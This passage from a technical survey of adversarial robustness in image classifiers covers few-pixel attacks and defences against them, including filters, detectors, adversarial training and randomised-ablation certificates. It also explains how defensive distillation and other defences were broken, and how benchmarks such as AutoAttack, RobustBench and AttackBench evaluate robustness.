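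Attackers can do better by training a generator network to produce sparse changes for any photograph. The training loss penalizes the number of changed pixels, but the penalty weight that will give the desired number is hard to guess. Song and Jung adjust the weight after each pass through the training data, raising it if the generator changes too many pixels and lowering it if the generator changes too few. This raised the average success rate of one generator, GPG, from 33.0% to 42.1% on the convolutional networks and from 9.1% to 13.5% on the transformers.

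In those results, some images could have more pixels changed than others. When Song and Jung counted only attacks that changed at most 10% of an image's pixels, GPG's average success rate over all ten networks was 8.0% without the adjustment and 13.7% with it, compared with 13.6% for Sparse-PGD. An attacker who can query the victim for scores has little reason to rely on transfer, because Sparse-RS succeeds far more often with far fewer pixels.

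## Defences against few-pixel changes

There are three main defences against few-pixel changes. Filters and detectors try to remove or flag the altered pixels, and adversarial training teaches the network to classify attacked images correctly. Testing can establish only that these two work against the attacks tried. The third defence, certification, proves that changing up to a certain number of pixels cannot alter the label, whatever method the attacker uses.

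### Smoothing away isolated pixels

The l0 distance counts the changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes, so most l0 attacks push pixels to extreme values. The result looks like salt-and-pepper noise, which consists of stray black and white dots. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, removes this noise well. For example, a 3 × 3 window might contain a white pixel at 1.0 and eight others at 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.22, 0.23, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26. The average is 0.31, so ordinary blurring would leave a smudge, but the median is 0.23, which removes the white pixel.

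*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tested this filter on images that the Carlini-Wagner l0 attack and JSMA had altered to make the classifier output a chosen label. The table gives the share of images classified correctly with and without the filter.

| Images and window | Carlini-Wagner l0 | JSMA | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 3 | 0% → 67% | 27% → 82% | 99.4% → 99.0% |
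| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 | 0% → 88% | 0% → 84% | 94.8% → 89.3% |
| ImageNet, 2 × 2 | 0% → 85% | not run | 69.7% → 65.4% |

The filter probably did worse on MNIST because the Carlini-Wagner attack changed about 5% of the pixels there, compared with 2% on CIFAR-10, so more of the changed pixels were next to each other.

Because filtering makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images, Xu and colleagues use it mainly for detection. Their detector runs the network on the original and the filtered image, adds up the differences between the two sets of scores, and rejects the image if the total is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that about 5% of ordinary images would exceed it. With several filters combined, the detector caught at least 98% of the Carlini-Wagner l0 examples on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 84% to 89% of the JSMA examples on CIFAR-10.

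These attackers didn't know about the filter. Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker who did, but only on MNIST and with an l2 attack. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted, and on 24% when it aimed for the least likely label. Success fell to 1% or less when no pixel could change by more than 0.3, but that result is little evidence about few-pixel attackers, who can change a pixel as much as they like.

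### An inherent limitation?

Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, argue that l0 attacks are detectable because their changes are large and isolated. Their defence marks pixels with an extreme value in at least one colour channel, skips those that are bright in every channel (often sky) and any large connected regions, and fills in the remaining marked pixels from their surroundings.

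On CIFAR-10 this restored the correct label for 87.3% of Carlini-Wagner l0 examples and 96.1% of JSMA examples, compared with 79.8% and 85.3% for a median filter. However, 87.3% and 96.1% are the best results for each attack and use different definitions of "extreme". A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has to pick one definition. The one that worked best against Carlini-Wagner restored the correct label for 88.8% of the JSMA examples, which still beats the median filter but by a smaller margin.

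Zuo and colleagues also trained a network to compare each image with its repaired version. The network detected 98.4% of the Carlini-Wagner examples and 99.5% of the JSMA examples on CIFAR-10, with false alarms on 2.0% of ordinary images. The attacker in these tests knew the classifier but not the defence. They report that the system also resists attacks adapted to it.

This limitation comes from the attacks of the time, not from the l0 distance, which doesn't require changes to be large or isolated. The five-pixel attack with differential evolution made fairly faint changes, and ATOS can cluster its changes if allowed more pixels. Even two adjacent white pixels can survive the 2 × 2 filter, because Xu and colleagues' version takes the brighter of the two middle values. An attacker who knows about such a defence can therefore try to avoid it, usually by changing more pixels.

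### Detecting batches of altered images

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a set of ordinary ones, rather than checking for extreme pixels. It takes the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer and measures how widely they spread across the batch and how much they change when slight random noise is added to each image. A statistical test then flags the batch if it differs too much from the ordinary images, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

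On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged essentially every batch of 50 images altered by Sparse-PGD, whether the attack changed 10 or 100 pixels per image. The attack didn't try to evade the detector. Zhou and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and used l-infinity changes of up to 4 levels. The detector still flagged 82% of batches of ten and every batch of 30 or more, but this doesn't show how well it would detect few-pixel changes made by an informed attacker.

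The detector flagged 35% of batches when only ten of the 50 images carried an ordinary l-infinity attack, and a single altered image would be much harder to catch. It also doesn't identify which images are altered, so it suits monitoring a service better than protecting individual predictions.

### Training on few-pixel attacks

In adversarial training, the developer alters each batch of training images to fool the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. Zhong, Huang and Liu did this with Sparse-PGD and called the result sAT. Their second version, sTRADES, uses a loss with one term that penalizes wrong answers on ordinary images and another that penalizes differences between the scores on an attacked image and those on the original. The weight on the second term sets the balance between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness.

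Adversarial training with a 20-step Sparse-PGD attack on every batch takes about 21 times as much compute as ordinary training, because each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass, the same as an ordinary training step.

sTRADES and sAT lower ordinary accuracy by at most about 9 and 16 percentage points, respectively, compared with the 94.8% of Xu and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network. These limits follow from the tests in the previous section, where σ-zero failed to break 85.8% of the images on sTRADES and 78.4% on sAT. An image counts as unbroken only if the network also classifies the original correctly, so each network's ordinary accuracy must be at least as high as its percentage of unbroken images.

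In return, sAT and sTRADES withstand 20-pixel attacks far better than networks trained on l2 or l-infinity attacks. However, part of their apparent strength against Sparse-PGD arises because their gradients are misleading about which pixels to change. The gradients are also misleading about colours. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested attacks that add a random pixel and give it the extreme colour that the gradient favours. On nine other CIFAR-10 networks, this change was 1.3 to 3.0 times as likely to help the attack as one with a random extreme colour, but on sAT and sTRADES it was 10% to 16% less likely to help.

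### Why l-infinity training may not help

Most adversarial training uses l-infinity attacks, which make small changes to every pixel. Suppose two linear classifiers both favour the true class of a digit by a margin of 1.0. Changing one pixel by its full range shifts the margin by 0.02 in classifier A, which uses all 784 pixels, and by 0.4 in classifier B, which uses only ten. Shifting every pixel by 0.06 of that range lowers A's margin by 0.94 and B's by only 0.24, so l-infinity training favours classifiers like B. But changing three pixels by their full range lowers B's margin by 1.2, enough to change the label, whereas A can withstand nearly 50 such changes.

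Xu and colleagues found the same contrast with another filter, which rounds every MNIST pixel to black or white. It raised accuracy on Carlini-Wagner l-infinity examples from 0% to 100%, because a shift of 0.3 can't take a black pixel past the halfway point. Accuracy on the l0 examples stayed at 0%, because those attacks change pixels fully from black to white or white to black.

Some direct evidence suggests that l-infinity training can make networks more vulnerable to few-pixel changes. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) cites tests on MNIST by Schott and colleagues, in which a black-box l0 attack needed a median of 9 pixels on an undefended network but only 4 on one trained against l-infinity attacks. This is a single dataset, and the effect may differ on colour photographs.

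### A certificate from random votes

Levine and Feizi's defence, randomised ablation, picks k pixels of an image at random, hides the rest and records the network's label as one vote. It repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common label. A special code marks the hidden pixels so that the network can tell them from black ones.

The proof has four steps.

1. An image has d pixels, and the attacker changes ρ of them. One vote can use any of C(d, k) sets of pixels, all equally likely, and C(d − ρ, k) of these sets contain no changed pixel. The chance that a vote misses every change is therefore C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k).
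2. A vote that misses every change has exactly the same input as before, so it gives the same label.
3. Only the other votes can change. Their share is Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k), so no label can gain or lose more than Δ.
4. If the original label had a share p of the votes, it keeps at least p − Δ. It still has a majority if p − Δ > 0.5, or p > 0.5 + Δ.

For an MNIST image with d = 784 pixels, k = 45 retained pixels and ρ = 8 changed pixels, a vote misses all the changes with probability 0.622, so Δ, the probability that it includes at least one, is 0.378. The label is safe if it has more than 87.8% of the votes. For nine changed pixels, it needs more than 91.4%. For twelve, Δ is 0.511, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough. The method can certify a number of changes only if more than half of the votes miss all of them.

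The choice of k is therefore a compromise. When few pixels are visible, few votes include a changed pixel, but the network often can't recognise the digit. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, and its last column shows the highest count the formula allows. The median covers all test images, including misclassified ones, which count as failures.

| Pixels per vote | Accuracy | Median certified pixels | Highest possible |
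|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none | 101 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

Running every possible vote would take far too long, so Levine and Feizi estimate p cautiously from about 10,000 random ones. Each certificate therefore holds with 95% confidence.

A second version of the condition compares the top label with its strongest rival. The top label can lose Δ and the rival can gain Δ, so the top label is safe if its lead is more than 2Δ. This shows why a chosen label is harder to reach than just any wrong label. Suppose the original label has 80% of the votes, one rival has 20% and the attacker's target has none. With k = 45 on MNIST, the certificate rules out every wrong label for up to six changed pixels, and it rules out the target for up to eight.

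Hiding pixels works much better than replacing them with random values, which Lee and colleagues had done in a similar certificate. They certified a median of 4 changed pixels on MNIST and a single changed colour value on ImageNet, while Levine and Feizi, who hid pixels, reached 8 and 16 pixels. Random replacement gives the network no indication of which pixels are genuine. Levine and Feizi calculate that hiding pixels gives the network more than twice as much information when both methods certify one change to an ImageNet-sized image.

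### Tightening the bound

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, improved the bound slightly by rounding the estimated vote shares in the defender's favour. They could do this because the number of possible votes is finite, which makes every true vote share a multiple of 1/C(d, k). But with k = 50, a CIFAR-10 image has more than 10⁸⁰ possible votes, so the rounding made a negligible difference.

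Estimating every label's share of the votes together helped more than rounding, because the defender no longer has to assume that all the remaining votes went to one other label. With five changed pixels, this raised the percentage of images with a certified correct label from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet.

Jia and colleagues also certify that the correct label stays among the top k labels, which suits services that return a list of k labels. To push a label out of the top three, an attacker has to lift three others above it, and those three must share the votes the attacker can change. With five changed pixels, the correct label was certain to stay in the top three for 69.2% of ImageNet photographs. Converting an l2 certificate into a pixel count gave only 9.0%.

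Their most important result is that the bound for a single label is tight. For any higher number of pixels, some network with the same vote shares would lose the label or end in a tie, so a larger certificate can't be derived from the vote shares alone.

### Certified counts and successful attacks

The table compares Levine and Feizi's certificates with results from earlier sections on undefended networks. The attacks could produce any wrong label, and the networks differ.

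| Images | Accuracy without → with voting | Median certified pixels | Changes an attack needs without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% → 96.7% | 8 | 9.2 pixels on average (CornerSearch) |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% → 78.3% | 7 | 2.8 pixels on average (CornerSearch) |
| ImageNet | 76.2% → 61.0% | 16 | median of 5 colour values (σ-zero) |

On colour images, the certificate covers more pixels than an attacker typically needs to change to fool an undefended network, but the defence lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points. With 1,000 pixels per vote, the formula can certify at most 34 changes, fewer than the 50 commonly allowed in ImageNet tests, and the median among correctly classified photographs was already 33. Using 500 pixels per vote raised that median to 63, but overall accuracy fell to 52.8%.

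The black-box attack from Schott and colleagues needed to change a median of 31 pixels to fool Levine and Feizi's MNIST classifier, nearly four times the certified 8. Levine and Feizi argue that their certificate is tight because attacks on undefended networks need close to 8 pixels, but those networks are different classifiers from the one they certified.

The gap has two likely causes. The proof assumes that the strongest rival class gets every vote that includes a changed pixel. With 31 changed pixels, about 85% of the votes include at least one, yet half of the images withstood attacks of nearly that size. The network must therefore often recognise a digit despite a changed pixel. The attack may also have missed smaller sets of pixels that would have worked. Levine and Feizi didn't use a gradient attack, because a count of votes has no useful gradient. They also tested only 275 images.

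The vote shares can't give a larger guarantee, so raising the guarantee to close the gap requires information about the network itself. *FocusBranch*, described earlier, analyses the network directly, but its five-pixel proofs are for fully connected networks and small images.

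## How these attacks changed the testing of defences

A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. Most defences have no certificate, so the evidence about them comes from attacks, and its value depends on how strong those attacks are.

### What an attack can prove

The case for testing each defence with attacks fitted to it has four steps.

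1. A successful attack is proof. It has found an adversarial example at a certain distance, so the nearest one can't be further away. The robust accuracy that attacks measure is therefore an upper bound on the true value.
2. A failed attack proves nothing by itself. Either there is no adversarial example within the limit or the attack missed it, and the tester sees the same result in both cases.
3. Attacks are especially likely to miss on a defended network. They rely on properties of ordinary networks, such as usable gradients, and a defence can remove those properties while leaving the adversarial examples in place.
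4. A failure is therefore good evidence only if the tester has looked for reasons why the attack might fail and adjusted it to get around them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call an attack adaptive if the attacker builds it after the defender has fully specified the defence, using everything known about that defence. They also point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that no method does.

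Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. Sparse-AutoAttack combines several attacks because each extra image that any one of them causes the model to misclassify tightens this bound.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It uses a version of softmax that divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature:

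F(x)ₖ = exp(Z(x)ₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(Z(x)ᵢ / T)

A higher temperature brings the scores closer together. For the logits 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3 from the three-class example, the scores are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 at a temperature of 1, and 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 at a temperature of 20. The defence has four steps.

1. Train a network at a high temperature.
2. Record its scores for every training image at that temperature.
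3. Train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce those scores instead of the original labels.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

The scores contain information that a plain label lacks, such as that a badly written 7 looks a bit like a 1. Papernot and colleagues expected this information to make the second network less sensitive to small changes. They tested this with JSMA, their own few-pixel attack, on 100 images from each collection. For each image, the attack targeted all nine wrong labels in turn and could change at most 112 values. The table gives the attack's success rate.

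| Temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and colleagues also estimated that an attacker had to change 14.08% of the pixels in a digit instead of 1.55%, about nine times as many. As further evidence, they reported that the gradients had almost disappeared. At a temperature of 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation.

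### Why JSMA failed

Carlini and Wagner traced the tiny gradients to the change in softmax temperature between training and use. During training, softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The sum of their absolute values (the l1 norm) averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. In use, the temperature is 1, so softmax no longer scales the logits down.

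If the three logits were 200, 120 and 30, the second class would get a softmax score of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ and the third about 10⁻⁷⁴. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the third score as exactly 0. The slope of a softmax score F with respect to its own logit is F(1 − F), so the third class's slope is also 0.

The logarithm in cross-entropy normally makes up for such a tiny slope, but it can't once the program has rounded F to 0. L-BFGS, the optimiser used in the 2013 attack, therefore stopped without making progress. L-BFGS worked again when the attacker divided the logits by T before softmax or used the margin between logits as the loss. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the same division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

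The test in the distillation paper used the version of JSMA that takes its derivatives from the softmax scores, so the attack also failed because of rounding. The version that uses logits has no rounding problem but failed as well. Carlini and Wagner attribute this failure to the equal weight JSMA gives every rival class, a flaw they argue distillation magnifies.

This explanation is incomplete, because multiplying every logit by exactly 100 would multiply JSMA's a and b by 100 and leave its choice of pixels unchanged. Distillation must also have changed how the logits vary relative to one another.

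### Breaking the distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner trained their own distilled networks at a temperature of 100 and ran their attacks on them. These attacks use the margin between logits, and every one succeeded. The table compares the average changes the attacks made to images for ordinary and distilled networks.

| Attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
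| l0, MNIST (pixels) | 8.5 → 10 | 16 → 19 | 33 → 36 |
| l0, CIFAR-10 (pixels) | 5.9 → 7.4 | 13 → 15 | 24 → 29 |
| l2, MNIST | 1.36 → 1.7 | 1.76 → 2.2 | 2.60 → 2.9 |
| l2, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.33 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.92 |

The defence's own test had measured robustness by the number of changed pixels. By that measure, the apparent ninefold gain on MNIST shrank to about 20%. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for l0, but on CIFAR-10 distillation nearly doubled the l2 distance needed for an attack, though from a very low level.

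They also varied the temperature from 1 to 100. JSMA again succeeded less often as the temperature rose, but the average distance the l2 attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had weakened JSMA without making the network more robust.

In a second test, Carlini and Wagner attacked a distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network, raising κ, the required lead of the target class's logit over the others, and submitted them to the distilled network. Nearly all of them transferred once κ reached 40, twice the value needed for transfer between two ordinary networks. They recommend this test for any defence, since an attacker who can transfer examples from an undefended network doesn't need to attack the defended one directly.

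### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, as *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes. (According to the same survey, Papernot and colleagues later extended the method to deal with the numerical problems.)

Black-box attacks can expose gradient masking because they don't use the gradient. An attacker with white-box access can also run every black-box attack, so white-box access should never make an attacker weaker. If a black-box attack succeeds on images where a gradient attack fails, the gradient attack has missed adversarial examples. This happened with the networks trained on Sparse-PGD, where random search succeeded on many images that Sparse-PGD failed to break.

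The tester still has to choose the black-box attack carefully. A distilled network's scores round to 0 and 1, so the tiny score differences that some attacks use to estimate gradients usually disappear. Transfer attacks and label-only attacks avoid this problem.

Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks beating white-box ones among five warning signs of masking. The others are that

- a one-step attack beats an attack with many steps,
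- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images,
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, and
- a larger limit doesn't raise the success rate.

They caution that these signs may not cover every case. Many researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that it isn't proof, because some defences mask gradients without showing the signs.

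### Two surveys of broken defences

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. Against a fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

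The attack was their l2 method from 2016 with a new loss for each defence. For a detector that is a separate network, they treated "adversarial" as an extra class with the logit

(Z_D(x) + 1) × maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

where Z_D is positive when the detector raises the alarm. If the highest ordinary logit is 2.0, a detector output of 0.5 gives the extra class 3.0, so it wins. An output of −0.5 gives it 1.0, so it loses. An attack that makes the target class win in this enlarged network has fooled the classifier and the detector together. On MNIST it always succeeded, and the average distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

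The most resistant detector randomly switched off parts of the network, ran it several times and flagged images whose scores varied. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first attack tailored to it. That attack failed more because of its loss function than because of the defence. The loss included the detector's measure of variation, which was computed from softmax scores and therefore poorly suited to gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner then dropped that measure and optimised each image against many randomised copies of the network at once. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, although it needed about five times the usual distance from the original images on CIFAR-10.

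Other detectors had looked good because they were tested against weak attacks or on simple images. One caught 99% of the examples from JSMA or the fast gradient sign method, but only 81% of those from the stronger attack, while also flagging 28% of ordinary images. Another worked on MNIST because the borders of digit images are almost always black and the attack had brightened them slightly, but it found no difference between ordinary and adversarial images on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner therefore advise against testing only with JSMA and the fast gradient sign method, or only on MNIST.

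Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but none had a proof of robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design makes the gradients useless to an attacker. The researchers' attacks broke six of the seven completely, leaving accuracies of 0% to 9%, and the seventh partly, leaving 55%.

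One of the six defences replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row the same, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence when computing the output but substituted a smooth function when computing the gradient, which made the gradient slightly wrong but still good enough for the attack. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had kept 80% accuracy in its designers' white-box test. The new attack cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached alone. A transfer attack in the original paper had already cut accuracy to 67%, lower than in the white-box test, which was the second warning sign.

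Another defence randomly resized and padded each photograph. Its designers had called an attack that accounted for many random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices of size and padding, and made the network assign a randomly chosen target class to every ImageNet photograph they tested. They used targeted attacks on ImageNet because mistaking one breed of dog for another is only a minor error.

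Neither survey used a few-pixel attack to break the defences, so their counts apply only to l2 and l-infinity changes. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. They kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attacks with different limits on the size of the change.

### Can testing ever be enough?

A defence that survives an adaptive attack might still fall to the next attack. Any finite set of attacks gives only an upper bound on robustness, not a proof of it. Proponents of adaptive testing accept this and argue only that a failed attack is better evidence of robustness when the tester fitted it to the defence.

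Certificates can provide a lower bound on robust accuracy that is occasionally close to the upper bound found by attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe an MNIST network with a certified robust accuracy of at least 93.32% under l-infinity. Their attacks left it with 93.96% accuracy, so the true value lies between those figures. The certificates available for larger colour images are usually much weaker.

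A more practical objection is that fitting attacks by hand takes time and skill, and makes defences hard to compare. If an expert spends a month attacking one defence and a designer spends an afternoon attacking their own, the two robust accuracies can't be compared directly. Carlini and Wagner also had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the designers hadn't released their code. Croce and Hein found that researchers who tried to follow published advice on testing could still make mistakes.

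AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. Its developers recommend it as a minimum test for every new defence, but don't claim that it replaces adaptive attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that assembles the set of attacks automatically, using AutoAttack's members as building blocks.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

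| Part of AutoAttack | Uses gradients | Steers towards | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Yes | Any wrong label | PGD that sets its own step length |
| APGD with the DLR loss | Yes | Nine labels in turn | The same, with a rescaled logit difference |
| FAB | Yes | Nine labels in turn | Looks for the smallest change |
| Square Attack | No | Any wrong label | Random search, 5,000 queries |

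Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are targeted, but any wrong label counts as a success. They aim at the nine most likely wrong labels to search more thoroughly. On colour images, the targeted version of APGD with the DLR loss reduced robust accuracy further than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons.

The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss responds directly to the problem that distillation had revealed. In its untargeted form it is

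−( Z_y − maxᵢ≠y Zᵢ ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

where y is the correct class and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, with the first class correct, this gives −0.8/1.7, or −0.47. Multiplying all the logits by 100 turns it into −80/170, which is the same number. A defence can't weaken this loss merely by inflating the logits.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended networks that had no random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and more than 10 points lower in 13 cases. The table shows four of these networks under l-infinity, labelled by each defence's lead author.

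| Network | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Madry, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

If the study had used only cross-entropy as the attack loss, Pang's network would have looked like the most robust of its CIFAR-10 networks. Square Attack, the black-box attack in the ensemble, beat all three gradient attacks on Xiao's network and on eight of the nine MNIST networks, and tied on the ninth. It is therefore useful against more than just unusual defences.

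*RobustBench* (2020) used the method to build a public ranking. It lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best-known estimate of its accuracy under attack, which a later adaptive attack can still lower. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 defended networks in the ranking's four tracks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network under an l-infinity limit of 8 brightness levels has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on ordinary images. The best in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests had 59.5% accuracy under attack at the same limit.

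On that track, the defended networks are still on average 7.6 points less accurate on ordinary images than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. Three RobustBench tracks use l-infinity and one uses l2, so the ranking doesn't measure robustness to few-pixel attacks. Scionis and colleagues list this as a gap in current benchmarks. Sparse-AutoAttack is a comparable test for l0, but RobustBench has no l0 track.

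### Rerunning the attacks under equal budgets

A defence can look strong because a good attack was poorly implemented when testing it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) attributes disagreements between published comparisons of attacks to different networks and measures, faulty implementations and unequal amounts of computation.

Cinà and colleagues tried to remove all three in AttackBench. Their software counts every pass through the network, and after 2,000 passes it returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, which stops the attack from making progress. It also keeps the best adversarial example found so far, because some programs return the last one even if it is worse.

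Implementations of the same attack performed very differently. On CIFAR-10 under l1, the original APGD program scored 90.9% and the version in the ART software library 26%. ART's version started from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before trying small budgets. On ImageNet, however, the original program, which uses cross-entropy by default, fell far behind the AdvLib library's version under both l2 and l-infinity, scoring 39.1% against 97% under l-infinity. Some versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack ran two backward passes per step when one was enough. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, including one that crashed Foolbox's version of an l0 attack.

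Among the l0 attacks, σ-zero came first, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 against 85.3% for the next best and 66.7% for PGD0. However, the equal budget put PGD0 at a disadvantage because it needs a pixel limit in advance. The benchmark ran it at ten limits and split the passes among them, leaving about 100 steps for each. The l0 results also leave out JSMA, the Carlini-Wagner l0 attack and every black-box attack.

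Athalye and colleagues object to limiting an attacker's computation when the aim is to judge a defence. They argue that a defence doesn't make a network more robust by making an attack take ten seconds instead of one. The 2,000-pass limit is therefore better suited to ranking attacks than to judging how robust a network is.

No single attack in AttackBench found the smallest change every time, which is another reason to combine several. Scionis and colleagues choose the attacks in each set, and how many passes each gets, by how much they improve the result. Some attacks got only 100 or 200 passes. Over the whole range of l2 budgets, a set limited to 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 networks, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes at its usual budget.

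### What came from the early papers

The clearest influence of these attacks on later testing is the use of the margin between logits as a loss. Croce and Hein present the DLR loss as a version of the Carlini-Wagner loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled, and the 2017 attacks on detectors use the original loss with additions. Carlini and Wagner also helped spread the practice of designing an attack for the particular defence being tested, since they wrote the 2018 survey with a third researcher.

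Black-box research contributed the check for masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues take the term "gradient masking" from Papernot and colleagues' work on substitute models, along with the warning sign that black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks. Square Attack, which came later from the same line of research, now performs this check inside AutoAttack.

Projected gradient descent extends the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, and did not depend on the 2016 attacks or ZOO. Croce and Hein credit its standard form to Kurakin and colleagues and to Madry and colleagues. It supplies two of AutoAttack's four parts and is the basis of adversarial training, the defence behind most of the networks at the top of RobustBench.

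Few-pixel attacks have had the least influence on the standard tests, even though the distillation case began with one. AutoAttack covers l2 and l-infinity, and the l0 distance is used mainly in specialist comparisons such as AttackBench. Attacker-chosen labels have also had little influence. AutoAttack uses them to guide its search, but RobustBench counts any wrong answer as a successful attack.
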